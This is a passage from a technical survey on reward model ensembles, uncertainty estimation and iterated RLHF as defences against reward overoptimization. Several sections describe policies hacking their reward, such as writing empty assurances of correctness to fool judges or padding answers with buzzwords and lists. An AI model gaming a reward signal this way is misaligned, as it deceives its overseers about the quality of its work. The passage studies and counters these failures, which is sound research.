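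The amount of optimization may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward over a fixed number of steps. This explanation is less convincing because the gold reward remained stable when Coste and colleagues trained for longer.

For developers, the second study is the better guide to how ensembles perform with human preferences. The first is good evidence that an ensemble can remove errors caused by random noise and training seeds, but it can't show how many of a real reward model's errors have those causes.

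### One formula for the different rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They treat the models' scores for a response as a probability distribution over its true reward r. An imaginary adversary may shift probability toward the lower scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach becomes the combined reward:

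−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the models. The adversary does best by weighting each score r in proportion to exp(−r/β). For response A at β = 1, the score of −1.0 gets 83% of the weight.

When β is very large, shifting the weights costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, shifting them costs nothing and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals

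mean − variance/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only an approximation, because it leaves out terms for skewness and other features of the distribution's shape. The median is not part of this family.

The table compares the full formula with the variance penalty for the two responses from the earlier example.

| β | λ | A, full formula | A, variance penalty | B, full formula | B, variance penalty |
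|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −5.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For response B, whose scores lie close together, the full formula and its variance-penalty approximation agree at every setting. For response A, the approximation gives −5.82 at β = 0.1, although the lowest of the five scores is −1.0. A reward below the lowest score is clearly too pessimistic, and the approximation gives A such a reward whenever β is below 0.30. The full formula can't go below the lowest score, because its result always lies between the minimum and the mean. At β = 1, the approximation instead penalizes A too little, because it doesn't account for the one outlying score being low.

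Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%, and estimates of the remaining terms would be even less reliable.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, so that the developer doesn't have to tune λ. At the coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this would give λ = 50, a hundred times the value they found best for best-of-n sampling. The full formula would then give almost the same result as taking the minimum, because with five models its result is never more than β log 5, or 0.016, above the lowest score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was usually worse than the mean. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments and acknowledge that the two coefficients don't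 have to be equal, so tuning the degree of pessimism separately seems safer.

Pessimism is a choice, because a Bayesian version of the same derivation gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. The argument for pessimism is that optimization favors responses that the reward models overrate.

### Models from different families

Developers can now combine models from different companies, which differ in architecture and training data as well as random seed. This should make the models' errors more diverse, but recent measurements suggest that much of the overlap between their errors remains.

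In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer questions about how two sentences relate. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer to each question. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula given earlier the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

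The best single model matched or beat the majority vote. On one dataset it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the vote. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine models were again equivalent to about two independent ones. In the main test, going from five models to nine added the equivalent of only 0.2 independent models.

Correlated errors may remain a problem for ensembles as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on public leaderboards and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The most accurate models may therefore add less to an ensemble than their individual scores suggest.

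Afrin and Shihab tested how ensembling affects selection by having five reward models and judges from three families score 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems. The small language model that wrote the answers was right 3% of the time. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Using the minimum score, the variance-based penalty or a weighting based on the models' correlations raised this to 10.8%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the problems, so every rule failed on most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

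The differences between the rules were too small to be statistically significant, and the advantage over the best single judge was also uncertain. The benefit was clearer when the full ensemble was compared with all five single judges. Averaging raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overestimate of the selected answers. The study couldn't compare same-family ensembles with mixed-family ones, because both two-model combinations in the relevant test came from one family.

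*BaseReward* (2025), a project on reward models for text and images, reports that adding a Qwen3 8B reward model to its ensemble raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. The new model had trained only on text, so the gain may come from its specialization as well as from the added diversity. The experiment measured accuracy and did not train a policy.

The most direct training test is in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that a language model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the only judge was the current version of the policy itself, accuracy rose above 90% but eventually collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The policy had learned to write empty assurances such as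 "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities was already fairly cautious, because it gives great weight to a judge that assigns the answer a low probability of being right. If one of the four judges lowers its probability of "Yes" from 100% to 1%, the average reward falls by 1.15, as much as if all four had lowered theirs to about 32%. The policy nevertheless found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

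Showing a single judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it the answers to only 1% largely prevented the collapse. This protected the policy better than adding three more judges did.

These judges were small models following a prompt, not reward models trained on preferences, and the task had definite answers. None of these studies trained a policy against preference-trained reward models from several families, so it is still unknown whether such an ensemble would prevent the formatting and length problems that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

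### When disagreement should be kept

An ensemble can also represent differences in taste. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer and 30% a long one. A single reward model that always scores the same answer higher can't reproduce this split, but an ensemble can if the models that score the short answer higher have 70% of the total weight.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B to match the split in people's votes. The ensembles matched the votes more closely than any single model with a fixed preference could, and most of the improvement came from the first six models. The individual models had clearly different preferences.

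When the reward models in an ensemble represent different groups of people, variance between them may reflect disagreement between the groups rather than uncertainty. A variance penalty would lower the reward for every response that people disagree about, even if many of them like it very much. Before choosing how to combine the models, a developer should decide whether they should estimate one common reward or represent different groups.

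### Whether an ensemble is worth its cost

Five separate reward models take about five times as much computation to score a response as one model of the same size. Sharing most of the network between them or averaging their weights can reduce this. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes relatively little computation, whereas pretraining a larger one often isn't feasible.

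If a larger pretrained model is already available, using it may be better than building an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' results for best-of-n sampling allow a rough comparison of the two. The ensembles in the table average the scores of reward models pretrained with different seeds.

| Task | Ensemble of five | Win rate | One larger model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5 × 220 million | 72.1% | 770 million | 79.2% |
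| Summaries | 5 × 770 million | 85.0% | 3 billion | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 220 million | 75.2% | 770 million | 75.9% |
| Dialogue | 5 × 770 million | 79.2% | 3 billion | 77.9% |

The larger model did at least as well in three of the four comparisons, with fewer parameters than the five smaller models combined. Ensembles make more sense when the developer already uses the largest base model its budget allows, or when several good reward models are available for free.

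Public reward models are convenient to use in an ensemble, but many of them share a base model or training data, so they may make the same errors. A developer can check this on a few hundred labeled pairs by recording which pairs each model ranks incorrectly and calculating how strongly these errors correlate between models. If the average correlation is 0.4, adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four raises the equivalent number of independent models only from 1.8 to 1.9. Replacing one of the four with a model that makes different mistakes could help more, provided that it is about as accurate.

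For best-of-n sampling, the mean is a sensible default, because the cautious rules rarely did much better. For reinforcement learning, a moderate variance penalty is worth testing against the mean, together with a small KL penalty. The developer should still track visible features of the responses during training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, counting lists revealed a change that the combined reward had encouraged.

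## Cheaper ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty

An ensemble of separate reward models has to run every member on every response the policy produces. Fu and Xue (2026) timed this in *UMM-RM* with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model scored a batch of 32 responses in 0.38 seconds, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. Training the four models took about four hours instead of one. Memory can be an even harder limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that they could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models, because all three would have had to stay loaded during training.

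Designs that need less compute share most of the network between the ensemble members. They differ in what still varies between members, and some produce no uncertainty estimate.

### Several heads on one backbone

A reward model's main network, called the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its last layer, the head, turns the embedding into a reward. The ensemble that needs the least compute puts several heads with different random starting weights on one backbone, so the backbone runs only once per response. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, five linear heads have about 20,000 parameters in total, whereas four additional 7-billion-parameter models would have 28 billion.

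Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained policies with PPO on the minimum of the three scores. The gold standard was a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell as usual. The two ensembles reached similar gold rewards, both better than the single model's. The heads needed only one pass through the preference data, while the separate models needed three.

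This design loses diversity because all the heads use the same embedding. If the backbone represents a padded answer and a thorough one identically, no head can distinguish them, and the heads won't disagree. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving on summarization, in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suspect that their own result was better because their prompts were more open-ended, but they did not test this.

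### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the ensemble members differ inside the backbone too. It freezes a weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 16, A and B together have only 131,000. Each member gets its own adapters (the A and B matrices) and its own head.

A LoRA ensemble saves memory and training time, but not much scoring time. Each member's adapters change the values that pass from layer to layer, so the backbone has to process each response once per member.

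Adapters alone did not work well for Zhang and colleagues because their backbone had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole backbone with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on another. Policies trained with this ensemble scored 4.35 (±0.12) on MT-Bench, compared with 4.20 (±0.10) for the version with several heads and no adapters, so the advantage is uncertain. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble's rewards from their mean worked about as well as using the mean alone.

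The adapters can also end up too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, counter this by stacking the A matrices of all members and training the stack to have a high rank. The stack has the rank of a single adapter if the members are identical, and five times that rank if there are five fully independent members. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, as an approximation.

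On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ensemble of five ranked 72.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.0% for ordinary LoRA members and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. Training it updated only 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter base model, though the added term slows training.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the repeated scoring by averaging the weights of several reward models to make a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. They fine-tune the original reward models from one pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the dropout rate, the order of the data and the checkpoint from which each run starts.

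Averaging the models' weights works only because their shared pretraining keeps them close enough that the average is also a good model. WARM therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, even though such models gave the most useful diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In a simplified model by Ramé and colleagues, averaging weights also suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging scores does. A feature that a run learns with probability p is scaled by p when developers average the scores, but by p² when they average the weights, because weight averaging shrinks both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. Suppose 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another. The first feature then counts 4.5 times as much as the second under score averaging, and about 20 times as much under weight averaging.

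Accidental patterns that help a model memorize wrong labels tend to differ from run to run, so averaging weights suppresses them. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, averaging two models' weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging their scores, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. But if every run learns to favor long answers, p is 1 for that cue and averaging does not weaken it.

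A policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the language model that had also labeled the training pairs. Averaging more reward models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. The comparison with a conventional ensemble used only two members, because larger ensembles took too much computation.

WARM outputs one score, so a developer can't see where the original models disagreed. Keeping the original models for occasional checks would restore this information, but each check would take as much compute as running a full ensemble.

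### Merging experts after training

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Some earlier mixture-of-experts reward models select experts based on the meaning of the prompt and keep the experts separate, which makes scoring slower.

Fu and Xue use experts only during training. They copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One expert is always active and contributes 75% of the layer's output, while a router divides the other 25% among two, four or six of the remaining seven. After training on preference pairs, they average the weights of each layer's experts into one ordinary layer, using 1,000 preference pairs to choose the proportions for the seven routed experts. Training took about two hours instead of one. The merged model scored responses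 as fast as an ordinary one, and the unmerged version took 2.39 times as long.

GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies trained with these reward models. The policy from the six-expert version won 36% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 21%. Against a policy trained with the mean of four separate models, it won 22% and lost 18%. The policy from the four-expert version won 12% against that same ensemble-trained policy and lost 17%.

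Merging can also weaken protection against overoptimization. With six experts, the gold reward peaked and then declined when the policy trained against the merged model, but generally kept rising with the unmerged one. The ordinary reward models in the study were weak. Those built on two other small base models ranked only 39% and 48% of harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Like WARM, the merged model gives a single score and no estimate of uncertainty.

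### A Bayesian last layer

Another approach keeps one backbone and one linear head, but estimates how precisely the training data determine the head's weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses these formulas:

reward = θᵀz

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H = λI + the sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z is the embedding of a response, θ is the vector of fitted weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are near zero. A more exact version gives more weight in the sum to pairs whose two responses score similarly, but it takes more computation when the developer keeps adding data.

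Suppose an embedding has two features, accuracy and the presence of a table, and λ is 1. The training data consist of 99 pairs, and in each pair the responses differ by 1 in accuracy but not in their use of tables. H is then a diagonal matrix with the entries 100 and 1. A response with only the accuracy feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with only the table feature has an uncertainty of 1, because the data contain no information about tables.

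When choosing between two responses, the uncertainty of the difference in their rewards matters more than the uncertainty of each reward. If both responses contain a table but only one is accurate, each reward has an uncertainty of about 1, but the unknown value of the table cancels in the comparison, so the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.1. *RewardUQ* uses a separate interval for each response, which can make a comparison look uncertain even when the data are enough to tell which response is better.

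The method adds one small matrix calculation per response. But it treats the embedding as given, so it can't detect errors in how the backbone represents a response.

### Uncertainty and disagreement among annotators

A reward model can also output both an average and a variance for each response's reward. Training then assumes that the reward behind each label comes from a normal distribution with that average and variance. If two responses' average rewards differ by 2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88% of labels will favor the one with the higher average. If their variances add up to 4, including them lowers the prediction to about 77%.

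This variance mainly represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the labels that would remain with any amount of data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a birthday poem should rhyme. After training on 10,000 labels, every member of an ensemble will predict about 50%, so their spread will be small even though the annotators disagree. For an unfamiliar kind of response, the members may disagree widely even if all annotators would give the same answer.

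Preference pairs make the predicted variance hard to learn. If 77% of labels favor one response, the average reward difference could be 1.2 with no variance, or larger with some variance. The model has to use patterns across many pairs to distinguish the two.

| Method | Backbone runs per response | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | 1 | Epistemic uncertainty in the heads |
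| LoRA ensemble with k members | k | Epistemic uncertainty in the heads and adapters |
| WARM or merged experts | 1 | No estimate |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | Epistemic uncertainty in the last layer |
| Predicted variance | 1 | Annotator disagreement and other label noise |

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, one by the disagreement within an ensemble and the other by the variance of several annotators' ratings. The method lowers the weight of a reward when either is high. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they don't show how well the method works for language models.

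### Calibration and the RewardUQ comparison

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it matches how often the reward model is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives an 80% preference probability on each of 100 pairs. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of its predictions are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of this gap across groups of predictions with similar probabilities, weighted by group size.

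*RewardUQ* also tests the upper and lower limits of the predicted probabilities. If the true share is 70%, an upper limit of 65% counts as an error of 5 points and an upper limit of 90% as no error. A model could get a perfect result on this measure by always giving limits of 0% and 100%, so the researchers add a score that rewards justified confidence. A model counts as confident about a pair if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect rankings, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

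CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 50 of those and 4 of the 20 it ranks incorrectly. Its score is 50/84 − 4/36, or 0.48. If it were confident about every pair, its score would drop to 0.40.

The researchers compared four methods: 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA models, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. The dropout method trains a model with DPO and computes its implicit reward 20 times, each time switching off different random parts of the final embedding. They trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on RewardBench. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. For the LoRA and dropout methods, they used only base models with up to 4 billion parameters.

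The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the base model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads depend on a fixed embedding, and they improved greatly when the base model was already a reward model. With a general-purpose base model, LoRA and dropout did better because they also train the base model. Larger base models gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

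Calibration differed less, with expected errors usually below 10 percentage points. The small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model were one exception, as their limits suddenly became much less reliable.

The Skywork backbones did better partly because Skywork had already trained them on its curated preference pairs. This advantage is still useful in practice because the models are public, and a developer can estimate uncertainty by adding a Bayesian layer or several heads to a good existing reward model with little extra compute. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its ranking doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

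### Using the estimate in policy training

Zhai and colleagues subtract the average uncertainty of the responses seen so far from the ensemble's standard deviation, then subtract a multiple of the result from the reward. They argue that a KL penalty alone is not enough. For any one response, the penalty depends on how much more probable the policy has made it. If the policy samples a bad response that it has not made more probable, the penalty is zero or negative, even if the reward model badly overrates the response.

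In the summarization experiment, training on the mean of the diverse LoRA ensemble still led to overoptimization. With the uncertainty penalty, the gold reward did not collapse in any of four runs. The proxy reward was lower, probably because the penalty discourages all unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of responses whose rewards are uncertain in GRPO, instead of subtracting a penalty. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long answer full of buzzwords gets 20. The average of the four sampled responses is 9. After GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has +1.66, so training discourages the good answer.

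Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would get, such as the levels that 10% and 90% of ratings should fall below. On separate calibration data, they then choose how many neighboring quantiles to combine so that the resulting intervals contain 90% of the actual ratings. A wide interval means an uncertain reward. The method converts the width into a noise variance Nᵢ for each response and computes

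S = variance of the rewards in the group − average noise variance

advantage = S/(S + Nᵢ) × (reward − average reward)/√S

S estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences in quality and has a small positive minimum. When Nᵢ is much larger than S, the first factor is close to zero.

Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The variance of the rewards in the example is about 44, so S is about 18. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still uses the ordinary average of 9, which the long answer has inflated. The other three rewards average only 5.3, so the good answer would be above an average that gave unreliable rewards less weight.

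A single very uncertain response can also remove almost all of the training signal from its group. If the long answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise variance would exceed the total variance, S would drop to its minimum, and all four advantages would be close to zero. The published conversion makes this more likely because it overstates the noise variance fourfold. It divides the full width of the interval by 1.64, but for a normal distribution, 1.64 standard deviations is only half the width of a 90% interval.

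Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates of their method and 12 others by measuring how accurately each method predicted ratings on the half of the test data it was most certain about. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
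| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The gain over the best alternative is small on the first two datasets and large on the third. Each method made its own predictions and chose its own half of the data, so a low error can come from better predictions as well as better estimates of uncertainty. Pan and colleagues state that their method reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy training, so the effect of the new advantages on a policy is untested.

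### Responses far from the training data

An uncertainty estimate is most useful if it rises on responses unlike those in the preference data. Zhai and colleagues tested for this by tracking average uncertainty as a policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary LoRA members, uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, but it differed little between the good responses in that range and the overoptimized ones between 50 and 100. With the diverse members, uncertainty kept rising gradually.

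This is encouraging, but a rising average doesn't show that the most uncertain responses are the ones the reward model overrates. The gold model also labeled the training pairs, so the experiment has the usual limits of the synthetic setup.

A Bayesian last layer becomes more uncertain as an embedding moves in a direction that the training pairs did not cover. It can still fail to flag an unfamiliar response if the backbone gives that response a familiar embedding. *RewardUQ* tested the method on prompts and responses from outside the training sets, but not on responses from a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

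The intervals in Pan and colleagues' method provide the least assurance here. They mostly reflect how much ratings vary for familiar responses, and training doesn't force them to widen for unfamiliar ones. The guarantee that they contain 90% of ratings depends on new responses resembling the calibration data, which they stop doing as the policy changes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

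A developer can test any of these estimates by saving responses from several points in a training run, having people rate them, and comparing responses from the same point. If the ones the reward model overrated don't have higher uncertainty than the others, penalizing uncertainty will mostly restrain the whole policy, much like a stronger KL penalty.

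## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

The preference pairs used to train a reward model usually come from an early version of the policy, and the policy's responses become less like those pairs as training continues. A KL or uncertainty penalty limits this distribution shift by keeping the policy near responses that the reward model already scores reliably. Developers can instead retrain the reward model on the responses the policy now produces.

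Suppose answers to some kind of question improve up to 300 words and get worse beyond that, and the starting policy writes 100 to 250 words. Labelers always prefer the longer answer, so a simple reward model that learns "longer is better" fits the data perfectly. Training against this reward model pushes the policy to 600 words, where the rule ranks every pair in the wrong order. A few hundred pairs of 400- to 600-word answers would show that the rule is wrong, but another 100,000 pairs from the starting policy would not, because the longer answer is better in all of them.

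*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows formally that when a reward model can't represent human judgment exactly, training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's responses. That approximation is usually not the best one for the current policy, even with unlimited labels.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that a reward model's accuracy fell as responses became less like the training data. The model was overconfident on slightly unfamiliar responses but well calibrated on very unfamiliar ones.

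### Measuring accuracy on current responses

Accuracy measurements taken before policy training also go out of date. To update them, a developer can sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people label them, and count how many pairs the reward model ranks correctly. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes holding out 1,000 examples from each batch of new labels as a test set.

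Accuracy can fall because the reward model is out of date, or because a better policy produces pairs that are harder to rank. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 81% of pairs in which labelers called one response significantly better, but on only 55% of those they called nearly equal. A fairer test is to retrain a second reward model with some of the fresh labels and compare both models on the rest. If the retrained model is clearly better, the old one was missing something that could be learned from fresh data. If both do badly, the pairs may be hard or the labels noisy.

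### The loop and its early use

Iterated RLHF repeats the following steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Choose which pairs to label.
3. Have people or an AI judge label them, and set some aside for testing.
4. Combine the new labels with the old ones and retrain the reward model.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the supervised model or the latest policy.
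6. Return to the first step with the new policy.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this retraining. The researchers suspected that their reward model was unreliable at high scores because it had seen few very good responses. In each round, they collected comparisons of responses from their best policies, mixed them with the old data, and trained a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several policy snapshots at once.

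The final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the responses came from the base models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from the newer policies. Its training data included all three kinds of response, so accuracy probably fell more because the pairs were harder to rank than because they were unfamiliar.

A controlled experiment separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. It compared two policies whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model's comparisons all came from the base models, while the second's were split evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

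Meta collected preference labels weekly, including labels on its latest models before each new round of policy training. It collected over a million comparisons and trained five versions of its chat model. Up to the third version, the team fine-tuned each model only on the best responses sampled from the previous one. The third version was worse at writing rhyming lines, and the team addressed this by fine-tuning on top responses from all earlier versions. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) later gave open-source developers a detailed recipe for iterated training.

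### What to keep between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the main design choices over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs for 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, though part of this advantage probably comes from having four times as much data by the end. Using only the newest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round. These two datasets were no larger than the first round's, so fresh responses helped even without more data. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200, while it stayed positive in later rounds.

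Keeping old data also prevents overcorrection. In the answer-length example, a simple reward model trained only on the 400- to 600-word answers would learn that shorter is better and push the policy toward one-line answers.

Keeping the old reward models was less useful. Averaging the scores or weights of the 70-million-parameter models was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or minimum score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

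Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that started from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

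For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The gains might be smaller with real labelers, who are less consistent than the gold model.

Some newer methods update the reward model during policy training. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained with a fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% on a mathematics test after about 120 steps, while its reward rose to nearly 1. Updating the reward model alongside the policy prevented this collapse, and the policy finished at 58%. Using a rule-based check as the reward also gave steady improvement on this task, so the method would matter more for tasks without such a check.

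*EvoRS* (2026) revises its reward system after finding failures in the policy's own responses. On a role-play benchmark, a policy scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training with a rubric method and 66.4 after training with EvoRS. Both rewards used the same judge model. In writing tasks, signs of reward hacking increased with fixed rewards but stayed lower with EvoRS.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and the reward model without new human labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another approach, which trains the two against each other. These methods save money, but without outside judgments they cannot directly detect when people disagree with the reward model.

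### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. Each pair's weight is the product of two ratios:

weight = (current / original probability of chosen response) × (current / original probability of rejected response)

If the policy has made the chosen response four times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the pair gets a weight of 2. With long responses, the ratios can become so extreme that a few pairs dominate training. The researchers therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as probable then counts only about 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

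On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so most of the gain came from the KL penalty. The weights are unlikely to have caused the rest, because they were so close to equal. Retraining may instead have helped by producing a reward model with slightly different errors, which the policy had not yet learned to exploit.

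These policies continued from one stage to the next and kept improving, unlike those of Wolf and colleagues. The KL coefficient was 0.05 for these policies and 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues' policies. Although the reward scales differ, the lower coefficient probably let Wolf and colleagues' policies move much further before each update. Continuing from the latest policy seems reasonable only if each round stops before quality falls.

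### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning tries to spend labels on the pairs that will teach the reward model most. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure this with the Fisher information, essentially the more exact version of the matrix H in a Bayesian last layer:

information = the sum over pairs of p(1 − p)(z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ

Here z_A and z_B are the embeddings of the two responses, and p is the predicted probability that A wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a predictable comparison provides little information. Comparing two nearly identical responses also provides little, because their embeddings hardly differ. The most informative pairs therefore have p near 0.5 and responses that differ in substance.

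A batch should also cover different features. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and the reward model gives each response in a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If two pairs differ by 1 in length only, the determinant of the information matrix is zero. If one pair differs by 1 in length only and the other by 1 in accuracy only, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Shen, Sun and Ton choose the batch with the largest determinant. Across two datasets and three language models, this rule and a version that accounts for pairs already labeled did best among eight selection methods.

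However, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no significant improvement over random selection when they chose which comparisons to label. They trained ensembles on comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, their method drew 16 pairs at random and labeled the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. They tried choosing the pair whose winner was least certain, the pair the ensemble members disagreed on most, and the pair to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest reward.

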